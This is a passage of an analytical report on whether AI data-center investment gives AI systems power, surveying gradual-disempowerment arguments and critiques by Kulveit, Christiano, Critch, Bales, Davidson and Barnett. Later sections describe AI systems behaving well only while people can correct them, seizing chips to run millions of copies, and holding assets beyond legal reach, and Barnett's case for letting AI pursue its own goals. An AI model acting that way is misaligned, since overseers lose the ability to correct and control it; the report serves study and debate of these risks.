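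However, the cables stayed in the ground. Much of the fiber carried no data at first, and new owners bought networks for a small fraction of what they had cost to build. In 2003, Singapore Technologies Telemedia paid $250 million for a majority of Global Crossing, which had spent more than $10 billion building its network. WorldCom emerged from bankruptcy as MCI, which Verizon later bought. Internet traffic kept growing throughout the bust, and the cheap capacity later helped make online video and cloud computing affordable. Society became more dependent on the networks even though their shareholders and lenders had lost their money.

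After an AI bust, the servers would lose value much faster than the fiber did, but the buildings, power plants and grid connections would last. Other industries could use them, or later AI companies could buy them for much less than the original owners paid.

The chips might also keep running after a bankruptcy, because electricity costs little compared with the equipment. Electricity for a campus that drew 1 GW all year would cost about $1 billion at the average wholesale cost in PJM in the first half of 2026. That is 4% of the roughly $27 billion per gigawatt that Abilene cost to build and equip. Spending $27 billion might bankrupt the first owner, but a buyer who got the campus cheaply would only need enough revenue to cover electricity, staff and repairs.

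## Whether these allocations give AI power

When a bankrupt data center is sold, a company or an investor buys it, and the AI systems running there play no part in the sale. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could still lose influence to AI gradually, without anyone seizing it. By October 2026, CBS News had covered the idea for a general audience in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026), which quotes a researcher who calls it "a civilization-scale problem".

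### Four ways AI can have resources

Someone who talks about giving resources to AI may mean any of four things, which differ in who could take the resources back.

| Meaning | Who could take them back | What the cases show |
|---|---|---|
| Resources used to run AI | Owners, utilities and governments | Fast growth in spending and chips, slower growth in electricity |
| Resources owned by AI companies | Shareholders, lenders and courts | Very large holdings, partly rented or financed by others |
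| Resources directed by AI systems | The people who set the budget | A start, inside the laboratories |
| Resources that AI systems own or could refuse to give back | Perhaps nobody | No example |

AI companies do not own all the infrastructure they use. At Hyperion, Meta will be a tenant, and the AI models that run there will own nothing. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% of the campus, and Entergy will own the gas plants.

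An AI system that directs compute has more influence than one that only runs on it. Google DeepMind's chief says agents already control part of the compute for developing Gemini, and Anthropic estimates that Claude led about a quarter of its research in August 2026. Both companies can take these roles back, but doing so would become harder if their staff could no longer do the work.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers that were collectively much more powerful than humans. People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change.

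### Whether AI can own property

The law generally treats AI systems as property. Idaho (2022) and Utah (2024) passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, the status that lets a company hold land or sign a contract.

A company can own assets, however, and its managers could let an AI system make all its decisions. Some legal scholars think American law might even allow a limited liability company with no human members. The company would then legally own the assets while the AI controlled them.

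An AI system could also control something without any legal right to it. If it alone had the password to a cryptocurrency account, a court could rule that the money belonged to someone else but could not transfer it. No AI system legally owns any of the land, chips or power contracts in these cases, or controls them in this way.

People who worry about AI's growing power disagree about whether to limit what AI systems can own. Kulveit and colleagues list such limits as a possible remedy, along with taxes on AI revenue and rules that require human oversight. They expect the limits to work mostly as stopgaps, because companies would give up profits by obeying them and would look for ways around them.

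*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) proposes giving AI systems legal freedoms, such as the right to own property and enforce contracts. Barnett expects some AI systems to have goals that their developers did not intend. He argues that these systems would have less reason to deceive people or escape if the law let them pursue those goals openly. They could also trade with people, and both sides would lose the benefits of that trade if they fought.

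The drawback of legal rights is that they would deliberately give AI systems resources that people could not simply take back. An AI system that invested well could keep its profits and use them to buy more resources. Barnett's proposal is safest if courts and police stay strong enough to enforce the law against AI systems, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they will.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

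Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and markets serve ordinary people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and about 60% of the country's income pays for labor. To make a profit, a company usually has to hire people and sell to others who have earned wages.

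Governments need people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This need has given them a reason to educate their citizens and extend political rights. They have less reason to do so in what political scientists call "rentier states", which get most of their income from oil or similar sources. These governments depend less on taxpayers and can keep power by sharing the money with the army and a small elite.

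The next step in the argument is that AI removes the need for people. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. AI might learn those other tasks as well. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before machines can do everything. If the model is right, high wages in the early years don't prove that workers are safe.

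Competition could lead managers and ministers to hand AI decisions that they would prefer to keep. A company whose staff check every decision will be slower than a rival that lets AI decide, and may lose customers. A country that keeps human soldiers and officials may fall behind one that replaces them with AI.

Companies that profit from replacing workers with AI can spend some of the profit lobbying for rules that let them replace more. The tobacco industry spent money for decades to influence both laws and public attitudes. AI systems would also supply more of people's news, advice and company, which could change how people feel about AI replacing workers.

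Governments could tax AI and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues think this would move the problem rather than solve it. Citizens would depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on their work. They would have only elections to keep the payments coming.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes loss of control as the gradual build-up of many local decisions to delegate, which are often rational, so it can happen without anyone wanting it. A person or company that notices it has delegated too much can change course, but humanity has no central authority that sets its goals and could do the same.

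### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of human disempowerment. In one, **relative disempowerment**, people stay comfortable or even grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy and make fewer of its decisions. Economic growth might look excellent while most activity has little to do with what people want.

In **absolute disempowerment**, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. One way this could happen is through competition for land, energy and raw materials. If AI systems can earn more from a unit of electricity than a household can pay for it, the electricity will go to the AI systems.

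Suppose a household uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month at 15 cents each, which costs $135. If AI companies bid the price up to 50 cents, the same electricity would cost $450. A family that earns $5,000 a month would spend 9% of its income on electricity and could manage. A family that has lost its wages and lives on a $1,000 monthly payment would spend 45%. High prices do the most harm when incomes also fall, so the claim about land and energy depends on the claim about labor.

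Neither degree has to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases where people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Depending on AI, or delegating to it for a limited time, does not meet that definition. If Loudoun County gets 40% of its revenue from data centers, it is dependent but not permanently disempowered, because its voters can still replace the county board.

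### Earlier versions of the argument

Christiano published an early version of this argument in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He starts from the observation that machine learning is best at goals that people can easily measure. It is easier to train a system to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, or to raise an investor's wealth on paper than to increase what the investor controls. He argues that as these systems improve, the measured goals match what people wanted less and less. In his scenario, investors still nominally own profitable companies, but advisers who manipulate them decide how their money is used.

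Christiano expects a few states to slow down and then fall behind economically and militarily, in a scenario he calls "going out with a whimper". He also doubts there will be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, since people will be getting richer for a while.

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, wrote about competition between companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his main story, software first helps managers and then replaces them. Highly automated companies in construction, materials and utilities trade mostly with each other and form a "production web" that needs no human input. Regulators can't follow what the companies do, and countries with strict rules lose business to countries with looser ones. The companies eventually use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland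 and drinking water.

Critch tells the story three ways, with different jobs automated first, to show that the order hardly matters. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Making one company safe or shutting it down would likewise leave the competition in place. He thinks people would also have to reduce the pressure to compete.

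In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) examines the more familiar fear that AI systems will actively seize power. He distinguishes the ability to do things from the ability to make others do things. An AI system can gain the first ability without anyone losing it, as a scientist who cures a disease gains wealth while patients gain health. But when a resource is scarce, one party's gain can leave others with less. This happened in the PJM capacity auctions, where expected demand from data centers pushed up the price of a limited supply of capacity, and households' bills rose.

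Active takeover also requires AI systems with goals of their own and, for the worst outcomes, goals that no amount of resources would satisfy. Bales considers the evidence for such goals speculative. Gradual disempowerment does not require such goals, so it is harder to rule out by testing individual AI systems. It does assume that owners and governments will keep handing over decisions even when the results start to harm them.

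### Whether the winners would be people

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI and power, challenges that assumption in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He agrees that workers could lose their wages and that governments might neglect them, but he argues that people would still own the companies by default. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to owners of capital. If they do, competition among cheap copies could push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax anything left over.

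Davidson also sees no competitive reason for AI systems to own capital. An owner who lets an AI system invest without oversight can still keep the profits, and would do as well as an AI system investing for itself.

He therefore expects power to concentrate in a small group of owners, executives and officials. He guesses that extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals is about ten times as likely as everyone losing power even though developers have learned to make AI do what they intend. The leaders of a few governments and companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and they could probably reach an agreement because there would be so few of them.

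Defenders of the original argument reply that legal ownership may give little control. British officials collect taxes in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how much they collect or how the government spends it. An institution's AI might similarly serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge. Critics of this example point out that one English king was executed and another deposed, which resembles a violent takeover more than a gradual, unnoticed one.

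Property rights also depend on a state that enforces them. A worker who loses their savings can earn more, but a person who lives entirely on investments cannot. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and lost ground to entrepreneurs. The entrepreneurs were also people, so the example shows one group of human owners losing to another.

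So far, the cases fit Davidson's account better. Boards chose the spending, and investors own the results. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he has the final say over a 2026 budget of at least $135 billion. Most people could not buy shares in Anthropic until November 2026, when they were offered at a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its founders, employees and early investors received the gains up to that point.

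In Louisiana, executives of a utility that profits from building power plants shaped the regulators' decisions. They gained this influence through ordinary lobbying and secrecy, not because of any AI system's goals.

The economist Roger Myerson (2026) also warns, in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, that AI's economic benefits may come with a concentration of global power that undermines political institutions, unless people strengthen the local foundations of those institutions. County boards and state commissions are examples of these foundations, and they issued most of the refusals in these cases.

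Power could also concentrate among a few people first and then pass to AI. If a few owners controlled most AI systems and relied on them for every decision, far fewer people would be able to notice a problem and object. Davidson finds the argument more convincing when he pictures markets and competition disempowering most people while a small elite keeps its position.

### Whether AI's share is too small to matter

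AI uses a small share of most resources. Data centers used 1.7% of the world's electricity in 2025, and American data centers occupy at most a few hundredths of 1% of the country's land. AI would have to grow for a long time before it competed with people for energy everywhere.

The IEA's forecast for 2030 implies that data centers' electricity use will grow 15.6% a year, while the world's total use has been growing about 3%. If both rates continued, data centers would use 10% of the world's electricity by about 2040 and half of it in the mid-2050s. Growth rarely continues at one rate for so long, so these dates give only a rough sense of how far away the extreme case is.

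AI's small share of electricity is good evidence against absolute disempowerment in the next few years. It is weaker evidence about AI's influence, because an industry can matter far more than its share of electricity suggests. Banks use very little electricity, but governments rescue them because everyone else depends on them. Households in PJM's territory also started paying more for electricity while data centers used well under half of the region's supply.

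Most of this electricity still serves people. Data centers use it to answer questions, sort photographs or write software for customers. An aluminum smelter of the same size would raise its neighbors' power bills in much the same way, so higher bills by themselves don't show that AI is gaining power. AI would be taking energy from people only if the demand came from AI systems pursuing their own purposes, or from companies whose activities no longer served any human customer.

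The computing power that AI laboratories use for their own research comes closest to giving AI power, because AI increasingly uses it to improve AI. The companies still expect to sell the resulting models to people and businesses.

### Whether voters and institutions can hold back

Kulveit and colleagues say that people steer institutions partly by voting. Voting was clearly effective against the Digital Gateway and in nearly all the local ballot measures of November 2026.

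Loudoun County resembles a small rentier state in that it relies largely on data center taxes and has cut the tax rate on homes by more than a third since 2012. Its board still paused data center applications, which is evidence against the idea that such income makes governments ignore their residents.

The test was easier for the board than it looks, though, because the pause leaves existing projects alone and Loudoun keeps the revenue it already depends on. A vote to close some of those projects would be much stronger evidence of whether the county could choose its residents over its income. Loudoun's residents are also still workers, taxpayers and consumers, and according to the argument, they will lose influence after AI has replaced much of their labor.

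Christiano and Critch both predict in their essays that places refusing AI developers these resources will fall behind those that accept. There are mild signs of this, as investment has been moving from Northern Virginia toward Texas and the Midwest. But Virginia has not become noticeably poorer by refusing, and the places that accepted have started to object too. If refusals spread widely, developers will have fewer places to go.

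The voters mostly objected to local effects rather than to AI itself, which matters for the longer term. County boards cannot vote on whether a laboratory lets AI systems choose its experiments, because that decision needs no permit.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give another reason to expect slow change. They consider AI a transformative technology but think that how fast people and organizations change will limit its effects more than AI's abilities will. For example, AI might help scientists find drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected them.

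Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming a separate species with their own interests.

The electricity cases strongly support their view of the pace. In Texas and Ireland, new connections are far behind what developers want. But delegation inside the laboratories took months rather than years. Software spreads quickly through an organization that wants it and writes its own rules. Hospitals, courts and armies have more reason to move slowly.

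A slower process also leaves more time to respond. Davidson argues that people will understand gradual disempowerment much better once it begins, and could use AI to help them deal with it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the process might weaken the institutions that would have to respond. Waiting also makes reversal more expensive, even if the problem develops slowly, because companies build more and people come to depend on what they build.

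A halt in technical progress would help as well. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. An investment bust could interrupt that progress for some years, although the telecoms bust did little to stop the internet.

### Whether a loss of relative power is bad

Some people accept that AI may gain relative power but do not think that would be a disaster. Responding to Kulveit and colleagues in January 2025, Barnett compared humanity to the aristocracy during the industrial revolution. Aristocrats lost influence as a class, but many stayed rich, and most other people became better off. People could similarly lose relative power while gaining from trade with AI systems.

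Barnett adds that AI systems might deserve moral consideration. If they can have experiences or interests that matter, a future in which they peacefully pursue their own goals could be good. He compares this to parents wanting their children to grow up and live their own lives. The boundary between biological and artificial minds seems arbitrary to him.

Barnett argues that if machines did almost everything better than people, people would still have property to trade. Retired people already live on savings and investments without selling their labor, and the law protects them from everyone who could overpower them. But other people vote for those protections because they expect to grow old themselves, and AI systems might have no such reason to maintain them.

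Davidson objects to treating every decision that passes to AI as a loss. People are often selfish or incompetent, and AI systems that reliably served human interests might govern better and give people more effective control over their future. Whether delegation is bad would then depend on whose interests the AI served and whether people could tell if it stopped serving them.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that relative disempowerment might leave people living well. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose communities have little influence over the states around them. They still consider it an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer choose how to use its resources.

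Bales adds that if AI systems with moral status already existed in large numbers, it might be just for them to have most of the influence, but this would not show that people today ought to create them. Societies are building data centers before anyone has settled whether AI systems have interests.

### What each account predicts

The disagreement is partly about values, but the accounts also lead to different expectations. The table compares gradual disempowerment with concentration of power among people, and with the view that AI is an ordinary industry whose pace depends on institutions.

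| | Gradual disempowerment | Concentration among people | Ordinary industry | Cases so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | Land and energy keep rising faster than household incomes | Households pay more while owners profit | Prices rise in a shortage and fall when supply catches up | Higher bills in PJM's territory, with little new supply yet |
| Ownership | AI systems gain control of assets, on paper or in practice | A few people and companies own a growing share | Owners change as companies succeed or fail | People and companies own everything |
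| Refusals | Refusing becomes costly, then rare or ineffective | Rich companies get around refusals | Refusals change projects and rules | Many more in 2026, some of them decisive |

The clearest evidence, on ownership, counts against any claim that AI systems already hold power of their own and is compatible with both other accounts. It is less informative about the future, because gradual disempowerment would begin while people were still the owners.

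Prices do not yet distinguish between the three accounts, because all three predict higher prices during a shortage. If PJM's capacity price falls in the 2030s, after new power plants have had time to open, the shortage will look like an ordinary construction delay. If the price stays high while wages fall, the concern about land and energy will become much more serious.

Refusals became more common in 2026, whereas the theory of gradual disempowerment predicts that they will become rarer in its later stages. But those stages should come only after AI has replaced most human labor. The refusals would be stronger evidence against the theory if they reduced the total amount of computing that companies build, which they had not visibly done by December 2026.

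Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labor and capital. Anthropic's estimate of how much research Claude leads is one of the few published numbers of this kind. No utility, county or grid operator collects anything similar, so the statistics that are easiest to find cover the resources AI uses and almost none of the decisions it makes.

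### More computing to take over

The amount of computing hardware also matters if AI systems, or people using them, later try to seize power suddenly. They could take over chips that other people own and control today. A larger stock of chips could run more copies of an AI system, or run each copy faster.

For example, suppose a future system needed ten H100 chips to run one copy. The 15 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI counted in January 2026 could run 1.5 million copies. If the stock grows to about 94 million by the end of 2027, it could run 9.4 million. Nobody would have given those AI systems any power in the meantime, but whoever gained control of the chips could put about six times as many copies to work.

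A large stock of chips also makes sudden progress more dangerous. If researchers found a way to build a much more capable system, its developer could immediately run it on existing chips. If there were fewer chips, the system could not spread as far until companies built more, which would give governments time to react.

Gradual delegation could also make a seizure easier. Bales says a takeover would be more plausible if, among other things, people were willing to hand substantial power to AI systems. In the second half of his 2019 essay, Christiano describes systems that behave well while people can still correct them. Those systems have less reason to cooperate once society depends on automation too heavily to recover from a widespread failure. A war or a serious cyberattack might then trigger a loss of control that looked sudden, even though the dependence behind it had built up over years.

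Bales mentions that a small group of people could also use AI to disempower everyone else. Concentrated ownership of chips would help such a group, because they would need fewer companies to cooperate.

More computing can also help defenders. If several companies and governments own the chips, those outside the attacker's control could be used to resist, and Bales suggests that people might be able to ally with some AI systems against others. A seizure is more dangerous when one company holds most of the computing or when the same AI model runs nearly everywhere, because a single failure could then affect most of the chips at once.

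Data centers also need electricity, cooling and repairs, and an AI system that seized them would eventually need new servers from factories that still employ people. Bales points out that this kind of dependence could give an AI system a reason to control people by force, but could also make peaceful trade the less demanding choice.
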